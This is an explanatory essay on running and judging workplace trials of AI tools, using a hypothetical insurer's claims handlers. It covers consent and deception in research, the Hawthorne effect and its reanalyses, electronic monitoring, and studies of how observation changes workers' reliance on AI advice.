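*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often approved of giving either of two options to everyone but disapproved of an experiment comparing them. Its 16 studies covered nine areas of policy and had 5,873 participants from three populations. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions. Some participants read that he had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, and others that he put them on posters. A third group read that he randomly assigned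 patients to badges or posters and would keep whichever worked better. Participants rated how appropriate his decision was. In a talk on the research, Meyer argued that businesses and other organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment on their own policies.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disputed the analysis. If 20% of people dislike badges and a different 20% dislike posters, each policy has an 80% approval rate, but 40% of people will dislike an experiment that includes both, even if none of them minds experiments as such. The experiment should therefore be compared with the option that each person likes least. When the critics corrected for this, the aversion to experiments disappeared in the seven of the nine scenarios that they tested.

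The original researchers then ran five new studies in which the same people judged both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, found that people could object to an experiment while approving of both its options. This answers the critics' main point, so some people do seem to dislike experiments as such. The number who do probably depends on the scenario. Participants in these studies also judged somebody else's hospital or company from a short description.

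Employers would need a further argument to justify hiding their experiments. If people object without good reason, an employer can try explaining. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a programme on research in ordinary medical care, summarises one suggestion from Meyer's talk, which is to tell people that nobody knows which option is better and ask them to help find out. That request would suit claims handlers well, since they can recognise a bad draft. The studies also show that people care whether they are in an experiment, which makes it harder to assume that they would have agreed if asked.

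### The case against

An employer can require workers to use a tool, but that does not entitle it to study them for any purpose. This objection is weak against a simple internal test that uses ordinary records. It is much stronger when the insurer films handlers' screens for a university or sends their corrections to a vendor, because the data then serves somebody else's purposes.

Secrecy matters even when the insurer acts within its powers. If it imposes the assistant openly, handlers can complain, go to the union or look for another job. But if they don't know that the insurer is counting how many of them it could do without, they can't object while objecting might still change something.

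Surveys suggest that many people mind being in a secret experiment. In *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato described hypothetical experiments to scholars and members of the public, randomly varying the experiments' features. Both groups disliked deception and the absence of consent, especially when it was unclear whether the research served a good cause. In some cases, half of the respondents said they would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent. These were political experiments, and handlers might care less about a test of office software, but they would probably care more if the test was meant to find out how many of them their employer needs.

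A trial is also hard to keep secret in an office. Job applicants suit natural field experiments because most of them deal with the company briefly and separately. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), another working paper, also used applicants to test AI assessment of interviews. But claims handlers sit next to each other, and half of them would have an assistant that the other half lacked. Microsoft's control group found out about AI coding tools without any announcement. If the insurer offers no explanation, handlers will come up with their own, perhaps that it has already chosen whom to keep.

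Staff who discover one secret test have reason to suspect that the next software update is another, and may start working as though someone is always watching, even after the trial ends. The insurer would then have caused the observer reactivity that it kept the trial secret to avoid. Deception can go wrong even when its purpose is sensible. Employees need to learn to spot fraudulent messages, but the GoDaddy email understandably angered them by promising a bonus that did not exist.

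Researchers often rely on debriefing to make up for the lack of consent. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests it for experiments that advance disclosure would distort. Debriefing is better than saying nothing, but it comes too late for anyone to refuse. A claims handler at an insurer, for example, might learn about a trial only after spending three months in it. At most she can withdraw her data, and only if someone still has the key that links her name to her code. If the insurer has already used the results to decide how many handlers it needs, withdrawing her data won't change that decision.

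Secrecy is easiest to justify in studies of old records, where researchers could ask only after the event and coded data carry little risk. It is also defensible in the interview experiment, since the company told applicants the truth about the AI and could have used it to interview everyone. The company could still have added a line to the invitation saying that it assigned interviewers at random and studied the results. That might have put off a few applicants, but it seems unlikely to have changed how many of the rest got jobs. Complete secrecy is very hard to justify for 400 permanent employees whose jobs may depend on the results.

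### Modified consent and authorised deception

In modified consent, the people running a trial tell participants about it and ask them to agree, but withhold the details that would spoil the result. The insurer could tell handlers that it will assign the assistant at random for three months, which records the university will see, and what the insurer has promised about jobs. It would not tell them that the university is particularly interested in whether they approve drafts without reading them, because handlers who knew this would read more carefully and make the measurement useless.

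In the United States, the Common Rule lets researchers withhold a detail from workers through an "alteration of consent." An alteration must meet the same five conditions as a full waiver, but it is easier to justify because researchers need to show only that the study would be impracticable if they revealed that detail. An ethics committee may let them omit or change standard items on the consent form, such as the full purpose of the research, but the form must still give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Workers would want to know if the results could lead to job cuts, so an altered form would have to tell them.

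Oddly, a full waiver removes that requirement as well. A committee can therefore let researchers tell handlers nothing, but it cannot approve a form that tells them about the trial and omits the threat to their jobs. Researchers should treat the limit on altered consent as a guide to what nobody should hide, not as a reason to ask for a full waiver.

Modified consent hides what the researchers hope to find, so handlers cannot adjust their behaviour to match it, but they still know that somebody is studying them. Withholding the hypothesis will not help if the control group works faster merely because there is a trial.

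In authorised deception, researchers tell people in advance that they will mislead them about some aspect of the study, without saying which, and people can decline to take part. The Common Rule takes this approach in its exemption for brief, harmless behavioural experiments, which covers experiments involving deception only if subjects first agree to take part knowing that the researchers will mislead them or keep them unaware of the study's nature or purpose.

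Some evidence suggests that warning participants of deception need not ruin an experiment. In a 2010 study of pain, Andrea Martin and Joel Katz gave people a dummy treatment and told some of them beforehand that the researchers would mislead them about part of the study. The treatment relieved pain about as well in those people as in the rest. It is doubtful that this carries over to an office, because handlers who know that something in the trial is false might well suspect the drafts first and start checking them, which is the behaviour the insurer wants to measure. The insurer could find out by warning a random half of the participants and comparing how many planted errors each half catches, but an ethics committee would then have to approve deceiving the other half without a warning.

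Authorised deception has another weakness at work. A patient can agree to be misled because she trusts the hospital to keep the lie harmless, but a handler must trust the company that decides whether she keeps her job. That trust is reasonable only if the consent form states the limits of the deception. The insurer should promise not to mislead her about job cuts, who sees her results or her right to leave, and not to hold a missed planted error against her. It would also have to correct every planted error before a customer received the wrong decision.

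## What observer reactivity is and how it biases a trial

Handlers who have agreed to a trial know they are being studied, and the change this causes in their behaviour is called observer reactivity. Most people know it as the Hawthorne effect, after studies at a Western Electric factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s, although those studies are poor evidence for it.

A handler may react to more than one observer. She may settle more claims because her manager can see her total, or because a university will write about claims handlers. The manager probably counted claims before the trial and will continue afterwards, but the university will leave. This difference is important when the insurer tries to predict the assistant's effect after the trial.

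### Reactivity and its relatives

Four other effects can produce numbers similar to those from the Hawthorne effect, which people often blame for anything odd in an experiment on workers. The insurer would need different evidence to detect each of the four.

| Effect | Why behaviour changes | Example at the insurer | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer reactivity | People know that someone is observing or studying them | Handlers take shorter breaks while the university collects data | Output shifts when observation starts or stops, though the work and the tools stay the same |
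| Demand effect | People guess what the experimenter hopes to find | A handler who thinks the university wants the assistant to succeed praises it in the survey | Researchers give random groups different hints about the expected result, and the answers follow the hints |
| Novelty effect | The tool is new | Handlers open the assistant on every claim for a fortnight, then only on the tedious ones | The change fades with each person's weeks of use, whether or not anyone is watching |
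| Placebo effect | People believe that the tool works | Handlers who think a redesigned screen contains AI feel surer of themselves and work faster | People with a sham version improve too |
| John Henry effect | The control group feels that it is competing | Handlers without the assistant work through lunch to show that they don't need it | The control group speeds up, while similar handlers who have heard of no comparison do not |

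The John Henry effect is named after the steel driver in American folklore who raced a steam drill, won and died of exhaustion. The control handlers in the first example of an announced trial showed this effect when they each processed an extra claim because they feared for their jobs. The John Henry effect and the demand effect are special cases of reactivity, since people must know about the trial to compete in it or to guess its purpose. Novelty and placebo effects don't require an observer, because a handler who gets the assistant outside a trial can still enjoy the change or put too much faith in the drafts.

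Demand effects probably distort surveys and diaries more than claims logs. A handler who wants to please a researcher can easily say that the assistant saves time, but settling two extra claims a day for three months takes much more effort.

A gain may fade because the assistant's novelty wears off or because workers get used to being studied. Suppose the treatment group settles 3 more claims a day than the control group at first, but only 1 more by the tenth week. If novelty explains the fall, handlers who first get the assistant in week ten should start with a gain of about 3 and see it shrink over the following weeks. If the gain fell because the whole office got used to the researchers, those handlers should start with a gain of about 1.

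Jones (1992), in *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?*, retells a trick from the original factory studies, in which an electrician pretended to change the lighting but replaced the bulbs with others of the same power. The women working there then said whether they preferred the old light or the new. They may have believed the light had changed, as in a placebo effect, or they may have been politely giving the electrician the answer he seemed to want. Their comments don't show which explanation is right, and they aren't evidence that anyone worked faster.

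### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

Between 1924 and 1927, engineers at the Hawthorne plant, which made telephone equipment for AT&T, worked with the National Research Council to find out whether better lighting raised output. They varied the lighting in three departments where women assembled relays (a kind of switch) and wound coils of wire. In the textbook version, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights.

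The most famous study began in April 1927, when researchers moved a few relay assemblers into a separate test room. They recorded the women's output for 270 weeks. The group was not a random sample, because the researchers picked two women and asked them to choose four others, according to the encyclopedia article *Hawthorne effect*. Five of the six assembled relays, and the sixth laid out the parts. Rice's *The Hawthorne defect* (1982) adds that the researchers first recorded the assemblers' output for two weeks without their knowledge.

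The secret fortnight was a sensible way to get a baseline from people who did not know that anyone was watching. But the move to the test room changed far more than the observation. Jones lists a smaller room, fans in summer, fewer types of relay to assemble, more freedom to talk, and an observer who took over some of the supervising. From the eighth week, the women's pay depended on the output of their own group of five instead of the whole plant. Each woman's extra effort then counted for a fifth of the total that set her pay, which alone gave her a good reason to work faster.

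On 25 January 1928 the researchers also replaced two of the five assemblers with two other women. In that day's log, the supervisor stressed bad feeling between the departing pair and some of their colleagues. Jones cites the historian Richard Gillespie, who thought it mattered more that the two had decided to restrict their output. They had averaged about 52 relays an hour. Their replacements averaged 69.5 and 73 over their years in the room, which made them its two fastest workers. These averages cover different periods, so the gap overstates the immediate jump. Still, the change of workers makes it hard to credit kindly attention for the group's rising output.

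Output did not rise whatever the researchers did, either. When they cancelled the rest breaks, it fell to about 4% below its trend.

The psychologist John French named the effect in print in 1953, more than twenty years after most of these events. He wrote that careful studies had traced the rise in production solely to the group's special social position and treatment. Jones could not find the studies French meant. French did cite the main account of the experiments, but it contains no statistical analysis beyond simple correlations.

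### What the reanalyses found

*The Hawthorne Experiments* (Franke and Kaul, 1978) was the first proper statistical analysis of the test room. Franke and Kaul found that the measured variables explained about 90% of the variation in output, which leaves little for unmeasured attention to explain. Their own explanation treated the replacement of the two workers as a sign of managerial discipline, which later writers disputed.

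Jones tested the textbook claim more directly. If workers respond to experimental changes as such, any change should raise their output. Of the 270 weeks, 24 began a new experimental period and 88 contained at least one change of any kind. Jones compared each woman's output before, during and after these weeks, then allowed for rest breaks, working days, illness, faulty materials and heat waves. Some estimates were positive and others negative, and nearly all were small enough to be due to chance. Jones concluded that there was "slender or no evidence" of a Hawthorne effect.

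This test does not rule out one version of the effect, in which the women may have worked harder for all five years because they felt special the whole time. The study had no control group, so on this reading it provides a single data point, and Jones accepts that the records cannot settle the question.

Researchers had long believed the data from the earlier lighting experiments were lost, but Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston for *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009; journal version 2011). At first sight, the first year of data supports the legend. Output in the three departments rose to about 10% above its starting level, while output per worker across the plant was growing by 1.4% a year.

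In the second round, the engineers changed the lighting in only one department. Output there rose to about 20% above the starting level, but it also rose substantially in a second department and less in the third, where the experiment had stopped. All three slowed down in summer. Part of the legend therefore comes from a general upward trend and the seasons.

The calendar also explains why each change seemed to have an instant effect. The factory closed on Sundays, so the engineers altered the lamps then and the new lighting always began on a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when nothing had changed, because Saturday's output was always very low. Anyone who looked only at the weeks with new lighting would have seen what looked like an effect of the lamps each time.

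Levitt and List did find some weaker hints of observer effects. Output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were running, after they adjusted for trends and the amount of light, but the difference vanished when they compared days within the same department and month. Workers also responded more to artificial light, which they knew the experimenters controlled, than to daylight. This comparison is useful because workers could infer that an experiment was under way only from the artificial light. But a typical change in artificial light, of one standard deviation, raised output by less than 1%.

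Workers may still react to being observed, even though the evidence from one factory is poor. That case shows how easily researchers can mistake the effect of a pay change, a new colleague or the day of the week for reactivity when they don't know how the same people would have worked unobserved.

### Four averages instead of two

The comparison that Hawthorne lacked uses Y(a,o), the average number of claims a handler settles in a day. The value of a is 1 if handlers have the AI assistant and 0 if not, and o is 1 if the trial puts them under extra observation and 0 if not. Even when o is 0, the insurer counts claims, so handlers are never entirely unobserved.

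Suppose the assistant is more useful than in the earlier examples, and the true averages are these:

| | Not observed (o = 0) | Observed (o = 1) | Effect of observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI (a = 0) | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| With AI (a = 1) | 24 | 23.5 | −0.5 |
| Effect of AI | +4 | +2.5 | Difference: −1.5 |

Handlers without the assistant work a little faster when someone is watching. Handlers with it slow down slightly, perhaps because they read each draft more carefully before approving it. The difference of −1.5 is the interaction, the amount by which observation changes the effect of AI. One equation contains all four averages:

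Y(a,o) = 20 + 4a + 1o − 1.5(a × o)

A trial can compare only two of these averages at a time if everybody in a group has the same conditions. If nobody knew about the trial, the insurer would measure the unobserved effect:

Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = 24 − 20 = 4.0

In an open trial, the insurer observes both groups equally:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) = (20 + 4 + 1 − 1.5) − (20 + 1) = 4 − 1.5 = 2.5

The extra claim that observation adds for everyone appears on both sides of the subtraction, so it cancels. This is why researchers often say that the Hawthorne effect doesn't matter as long as they treat both groups alike, which is true only if the interaction is zero. The −1.5 doesn't cancel, because it applies only to observed handlers who have the assistant, and nobody in the control group has it.

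The insurer might instead observe only the treatment group. This happens easily, because the assistant records how handlers use it while the control group may not even know that there is a trial, as at Microsoft, whose control developers heard nothing about the study. The comparison is then:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 23.5 − 20 = 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 3.5

Observing only the treatment group gives an estimate closer to 4.0 than observing both groups does, but only by luck, because its two errors happen to point in opposite directions. If the interaction were zero, observing both groups would give exactly 4.0 and observing only the treatment group would give 5.0. If only the control group reacted, as in the John Henry effect, the trial would compare 24 with 21 and report a gain of 3.0.

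A bigger trial would not remove this bias. With 200 handlers in each group, the standard error is 0.6 claims a day, so an open trial's estimate would be about 2.5, give or take 1.2. With 20,000 in each group, the estimate would be almost exactly 2.5, but the insurer would still learn nothing about how handlers would use the assistant unobserved.

The interaction could also be positive. If handlers ignored the assistant when alone but used it dutifully under observation, an open trial would overestimate its value. The direction of the bias depends on how observation changes people's use of AI, so determining it requires evidence about AI use itself.

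### When 2.5 is the right answer

Both 4.0 and 2.5 are real effects of the assistant under different conditions, so 2.5 is not a distorted version of 4.0. The insurer should want the figure for the conditions in which its handlers will work.

Suppose the trial introduces a dashboard that shows managers each handler's output and use of the assistant, and the insurer will keep the dashboard for all staff whether or not it buys the assistant. The insurer is then choosing between 21 claims a day without AI and 23.5 with it, so the assistant adds 2.5. The gain of 4.0 would apply only if handlers worked unobserved.

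If the insurer will remove the dashboard when the trial ends, the choice is between 20 and 24 claims per handler per day, and the trial's estimate of 2.5 extra claims is too low. If the licence pays for itself at 3 extra claims, the insurer would wrongly turn down the assistant. Across 400 handlers, it would forgo 1,600 extra claims a day because the trial's estimate implied only 1,000.

The 3.5 figure is also right when the insurer is buying the assistant and the dashboard together. Some vendors sell the dashboard as part of the assistant, so handlers without the assistant would have no extra observation. The package raises output from 20 to 23.5. The insurer may care only about that combined gain, but it would be a mistake to credit all of it to the AI.

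In practice, only some of the observation will continue after the trial. The manager's dashboard may stay, for example, while the university's surveys and interviewers go. The long-run effect could then be between 2.5 and 4.0, depending on which observer the handlers were reacting to. A single on/off variable o can't represent this, so whoever runs the trial should list who can see what during the trial and which of those people will still be able to see it a year later.

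### Hand washing on hospital wards

Hospitals offer much better evidence of reactivity than Hawthorne does, because they can count what staff do when nobody is watching. Auditors check whether staff clean their hands at the required moments, and electronic dispensers can record each use whether or not an auditor is nearby.

In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) compared hand hygiene on organ transplant wards with and without an auditor present. According to a summary by the Hartmann Science Center, dispensers on two wards logged each push of the lever for eight months, and the auditors wore tags that tracked their location. Neither the auditors nor the staff knew the purpose of the study.

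Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers elsewhere at the same time and 1.07 times for the same dispensers one to three weeks earlier. The most useful comparison is with the few minutes before auditors arrived, because it tests whether they simply turned up when wards were busy. The same dispensers averaged only 1.50 uses an hour in those minutes. The rate was therefore at least two and a half times as high when an auditor was present, and it rose only where the auditor was visible.

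Other hospitals have found smaller but still large differences. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that staff in a São Paulo intensive care unit cleaned their hands at 40.3% of opportunities when no human observer was present, a rate 25 to 30 percentage points lower than when someone was watching.

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, studied an intensive care unit in Germany where a trained student openly observed ten morning sessions. Staff followed 70% of the hand-cleaning rules during these sessions. Using dispenser records from other days, the researchers reduced this figure by 24% and estimated that the true figure was about 53%. That may still be too high, because the average use they report was a third lower without the observer (2.6 uses per patient per hour) than with the observer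 (3.9). Reducing the observed figure by a third would put the true figure nearer 47%.

Who does the observing may also matter. In previous years, when a hygiene specialist the staff knew well observed them, the unit consistently scored between 80% and 85%. The specialist may have counted differently from the student, but staff may also have tried harder in front of someone with authority. A line manager with a dashboard probably has a stronger effect than an unfamiliar researcher.

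An insurer shouldn't expect its claims handlers to react on this scale. Hand cleaning takes seconds, everyone knows the correct behaviour, and people often skip it. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a review, lists ease, low initial compliance and the number of opportunities among the influences on the size of the effect. Handlers can't triple the number of claims they settle when a researcher is watching. But if the trial measures something quick that people often neglect, such as opening the original file before approving a draft, the effect could be closer to the hospital figures.

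### A curtain in a phone factory

Observation can also reduce output. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a plant in southern China that made about one in 25 of the world's mobile phones. The factory floor was open, with long sight lines, and workers wore hats colour-coded by job. Managers believed that seeing everything helped them improve it.

Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary new recruits, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their fellow workers soon taught them quicker ways of doing the job, and then taught them to stop whenever a manager came into view. One student estimated that a trick for attaching bar-code stickers was at least four times faster than the official method. The company paid workers a flat rate per shift, so they earned nothing extra for working faster. They hid their methods because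 explaining them to managers was troublesome and using them openly could get a worker told off. The coloured hats let workers see a manager coming from a long way off.

Bernstein then ran an experiment on the lines assembling mobile data cards. An operator had said that they would be more productive with curtains all around them. Bernstein chose two of the 16 production lines at random and had them curtained off for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so 4 of the 32 shift teams worked behind curtains and the other 28 served as the comparison.

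Before the curtains went up, the chosen lines made an average of 216 defect-free units an hour. Afterwards they made 240, while the other lines went from 219 to 218. The chosen lines therefore gained about 25 units an hour, or 12%, relative to the others. Bernstein's estimates fall to about 15 units, or 7%, in the models that use hourly data and allow for lasting differences between lines.

The workers behind the curtains might have improved because they felt special, which would be a Hawthorne effect. Bernstein replies that the night shift thought the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, so its workers did not believe that anyone was studying them. Relative to the other lines, the curtained lines gained about 33 units an hour at night and 17 by day, but if attention were the cause, one would expect the larger gain by day. The teams swapped shifts about once a month,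 though, so it is unclear how long the night workers could have kept thinking that the curtains were for the other shift.

The experiment has other limits. Only two physical lines had curtains, and the curtains also changed how people worked together. Workers said the line felt more like a team, and they began to help at each other's stations. The company's computers still recorded each line's output, even though the curtains blocked the managers' view. In an office, the insurer could similarly keep its claims logs and still stop team leaders from watching how each handler uses the assistant.

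The nurses and the phone workers both showed observers what they thought observers wanted to see. On the wards this was the correct behaviour, so observation improved the nurses' work, but on the assembly line it was the official procedure, which slowed the work down. To predict the direction of reactivity in an AI trial, researchers need to know what handlers think their manager wants to see and whether that is also the best way to do the job.

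### Electronic monitoring

Most claims handlers are observed by software rather than by an auditor beside them. Psychologists have studied this for decades as electronic performance monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. It is an early version of an analysis later published with more data. In the 26 samples that compared the task performance of monitored and unmonitored people, the average correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.19).

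With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.11 corresponds to a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. At the insurer, where the standard deviation is 6 claims, that is about 1.3 extra claims a day, close to the +1 in the table of four averages. The conversion is crude because it assumes that claims handling resembles the tasks in these studies, but it shows that an effect of this size is plausible and not small next to a gain of 2 to 4 claims from AI.

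Ravid and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.12 and 0.26 in most settings. At the insurer, that range would mean anything from about 1.5 fewer claims a day to 3 more. Where employers gave no reason for the monitoring, performance was slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples and found no relationship between electronic monitoring and performance (a correlation of −0.01). Many of the underlying studies are artificial. In one, undergraduates spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box. Siegel and colleagues found that laboratory studies probably understate the effects of monitoring in real workplaces. Much of the fieldwork comes from call centres, where *The Invisible Eye?* found that agents had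 better call quality when their supervisors assessed them more often, although those supervisors may also be better in other ways.

The evidence on stress is more consistent. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress, which hardly varied with the purpose or type of monitoring, and Siegel and colleagues found 0.11. Monitoring during a trial could therefore make handlers' work more stressful even if the employer sees no change in output.

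None of these studies gave half of the workers an AI system, so they are evidence about the +1 in the table but not the −1.5. An insurer that read them all would know roughly how observation affects people doing their usual work, but would still have to guess how it changes the value of the assistant.

### Whether it wears off

If reactivity faded after a few weeks, the insurer could ignore the early data. The hospital studies seem to support this. *Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, reports 365,674 uses of dispensers on two transplant wards between May 2018 and January 2019. In the room nearest an auditor, uses rose from 3.98 to 9.86 an hour, but the effect did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. In the German unit, staff went back to their old habits as soon as the student finished.

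But these studies show that reactivity stops when the observer leaves, not that it wears off while the observer stays. The auditors visited for an hour or two at a time, while the software that records a handler's claims runs all the time. Workers at the phone factory had been constantly visible to managers long before Bernstein arrived, and they were still hiding their methods. The improvement after the curtains went up lasted for the five months of the experiment, so novelty is an unlikely explanation.

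People probably get used to an observer who never acts on what they see. They have less reason to relax if the observer can reprimand them or decide how many handlers the company needs. A steady gain of 2.5 claims a day over a three-month trial with constant monitoring would therefore not show that the handlers had stopped reacting to being watched.

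## How being watched changes the way workers use AI

The insurer's estimate will be biased if being watched changes how handlers use the assistant, even when both groups are watched equally. Handlers might use it less in front of a manager because relying on a machine looks weak, or more because the manager has decided that good employees use AI. There is evidence of both, but it is much stronger for workers using AI less.

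### Using AI less when an evaluator can see it

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. They applied for a job with a firm called BuildingAI and learned about the research in a debriefing. One then withdrew their data. The job took about half an hour and paid $10.

Each freelancer looked at 50 blurred photographs and chose one of 16 categories for each, such as bear, boat or clock. An AI system then gave its own answer. If the two answers differed, workers could keep theirs or switch to the AI's. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. They also knew that the firm would invite 30% of them back for a similar job at double the pay, and that a human resources specialist would score their anonymous profiles to guide the choice.

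Almog randomly assigned the freelancers to three conditions, which differed only in what they read about the specialist:

- In the private condition, the specialist would see only the percentage of a worker's final answers that were correct.
- In the public condition, the specialist would also see how often the worker changed an answer after seeing the AI's.
- In the public condition with reassurance, the specialist would see the same two figures, and the firm had assured the specialist that it had screened all the candidates carefully and that they had good records on Upwork.

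Everyone read that the specialist's only task was to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same work with the same AI, so a worker had no obvious reason to turn down good advice.

Workers in the private condition switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images, compared with 26.2% in the two public conditions combined. Final accuracy was 79.1% in the private condition and 76.4% in the public ones. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better.

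Being watched did not make workers better at spotting bad advice either. Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the private condition's results, which brought switching down to the public level. The simulated workers gained 20.4 percentage points of accuracy from the AI, and the real workers in the public conditions gained 20.3. Being watched therefore affected accuracy about as much as ignoring some of the AI's advice at random. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 85%, well above the average in any condition.

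Every freelancer had the AI, so the experiment has no ordinary control group, but the answers workers gave before seeing any advice are a fair substitute. About 55% of these were correct, whether or not switching was visible. The AI then added 23.8 points in the private condition and 20.3 in the public ones. Being seen therefore hardly affected unaided work but cut the value of the AI by 3.5 points, or about 15%. The insurer needs to know about this interaction. It is proportionally smaller than the invented one in the table of four averages, where observation cut the assistant's value from 4 claims a day to 2.5, while a 15% cut would leave 3.4.

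### Why relying on AI looks bad

Almog also tested whether workers were right to expect a penalty. Ninety-three of the rehired workers from the public conditions scored 20 profiles of other freelancers, and they earned more if the people they rated highly went on to do well. One extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and one extra point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. The evaluators marked others down for taking advice even though they had just done the same job under the same scrutiny.

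Workers would also have the AI in the next job, so being more able without it was not a good reason for an evaluator to favor someone who got 80% right with little help over someone who needed a lot of help to get the same score.

Almog's model of the decision shows how such a penalty reduces accuracy. A worker who cares only about being right should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If she expects a penalty of 0.36, she will switch only when she is less than 49% sure. At 60% sure, she will therefore keep her own answer, even though switching would gain her 0.25 of a correct answer on average. A reward for using AI also reduces accuracy, because she will then accept the AI's answer even when she has good reason to trust her own more.

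To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose whether public feedback on their Upwork profile would describe them as hard-working, skilled, or confident in their own judgment. In the public conditions, where the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more than average, 25.8% chose confidence, compared with 11.9% in the private condition. Almog concluded that workers fear looking unsure of themselves.

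This evidence is weaker than the result on switching, because Almog had told workers in the public conditions that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers and that the sentence could help, which nearly suggested the concern to them. That doesn't explain why so many chose confidence over skill, though. In a later questionnaire, workers ranked confidence as the least important of the three qualities to show employers in general, but the most important in work with AI. About 30% of workers in the public conditions also asked Almog to leave their AI use out of the feedback, and Almog then left it out for everyone.

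The reassurance did not help, although Almog had expected it to reduce the effect. Switching fell by 4.0 points in the plain public condition and by 4.6 points in the one with reassurance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers often explained that the message raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. An insurer that opens its trial by telling handlers it thinks highly of them might get the same reaction.

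A half-hour job for a stranger is very different from claims handling. The effect was steady across the 50 images, but we can't tell from that whether it would last for months. A team leader may stop thinking less of the assistant's heaviest users after seeing that they also settle claims well. But employers rarely judge people on accuracy alone, and Almog expects the effect to be larger in ordinary jobs, where workers can't be sure what counts. In a companion experiment, people still took less advice when others could see it, even though nobody's opinion affected their pay. So a promise to keep usage data out of performance reviews may not be enough to remove the effect.

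Whether the worker or the AI answers first probably matters too. Almog's freelancers had to commit to an answer first, so each switch showed that they had doubted themselves. The insurer's assistant writes its draft before the handler decides, so accepting it may look less like backing down, although a suspicious team leader could take it for laziness.

### Feedback from AI, and knowing that it is from AI

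AI can also review workers rather than assist them. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, analysed an experiment at a large Asian financial company on 265 new employees who phoned borrowers to collect overdue loans. An AI system or an experienced manager reviewed five of each employee's 100 daily calls, then emailed the employee a list of mistakes and suggestions for better wording.

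The company also randomised whether the email named the AI or a manager as the source of the feedback. It misled 135 of the 265 employees, telling some that a manager had reviewed their calls when the AI had, and telling others the reverse. This raises the ethical problems of deception discussed earlier, but it let the researchers separate the quality of the AI's feedback from employees' reaction to being told where it came from. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day over the month, in local currency.

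| | Email named a manager | Email named the AI | Effect of naming the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager wrote the feedback | 10,489 | 9,994 | −4.7% |
| The AI wrote the feedback | 11,882 | 11,212 | −5.6% |
| Effect of AI feedback | +13.3% | +12.2% | |

On average, employees collected 12.9% more with the AI's feedback than with a manager's, and 5.4% less when they believed the feedback came from the AI. The AI's emails identified about twice as many mistakes and suggested more corrections for each. Believing the feedback came from the AI reduced collections by about the same amount whether the AI or a manager had written it, so the two effects are roughly additive.

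An employer that told its staff about the AI would be comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one. The gain is then 6.9%, about half of what the AI's feedback achieved when employees thought a manager had written it. Tong and colleagues argue that the larger figure is the true value of the AI and that an ordinary trial would underestimate it. The larger figure does measure the quality of the feedback, but an employer could get that gain only by lying to its staff indefinitely, so it should use the 6.9% figure when deciding whether to buy the system.

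In a survey afterwards, employees who thought the AI had reviewed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. They also learned less from the feedback. Among employees the AI actually reviewed, those who knew it had stopped making about 14 of their original mistakes by the fourth week, compared with about 18 for those who thought a manager had reviewed them. The company says it meant the AI to help employees, not replace them, and the managers in the experiment had no say over promotions or dismissals. So the employees apparently already had a general fear of AI before the experiment.

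Naming the AI mainly hurt the performance of the newest staff. Employees with up to three months' service collected roughly 800 less a day when the email named the AI, while the difference for those with four months or more was not distinguishable from zero. Tong and colleagues suggest that longer-serving employees feel more secure. But nobody in the experiment had been there more than seven months, and many people quit call centres early, so those who remained may have differed in other ways. The insurer can't infer from this result how a handler with ten years' service would react.

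### Believing that AI is helping

In the call centre, believing that AI was involved made people do worse. Laboratory studies have found that this belief can also make people do better, even when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles in two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. Some believed that an AI system was adapting the interface to help them, but nobody received help and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone.

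Believing in the AI raised people's expectations of their own performance, and those expectations stayed higher after they had done the puzzles. People who expected to do better also solved more puzzles, but this is only a correlation, and good puzzle solvers presumably expect to do well whatever they believe about the software. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) provides more direct evidence, as participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI system, even after the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly.

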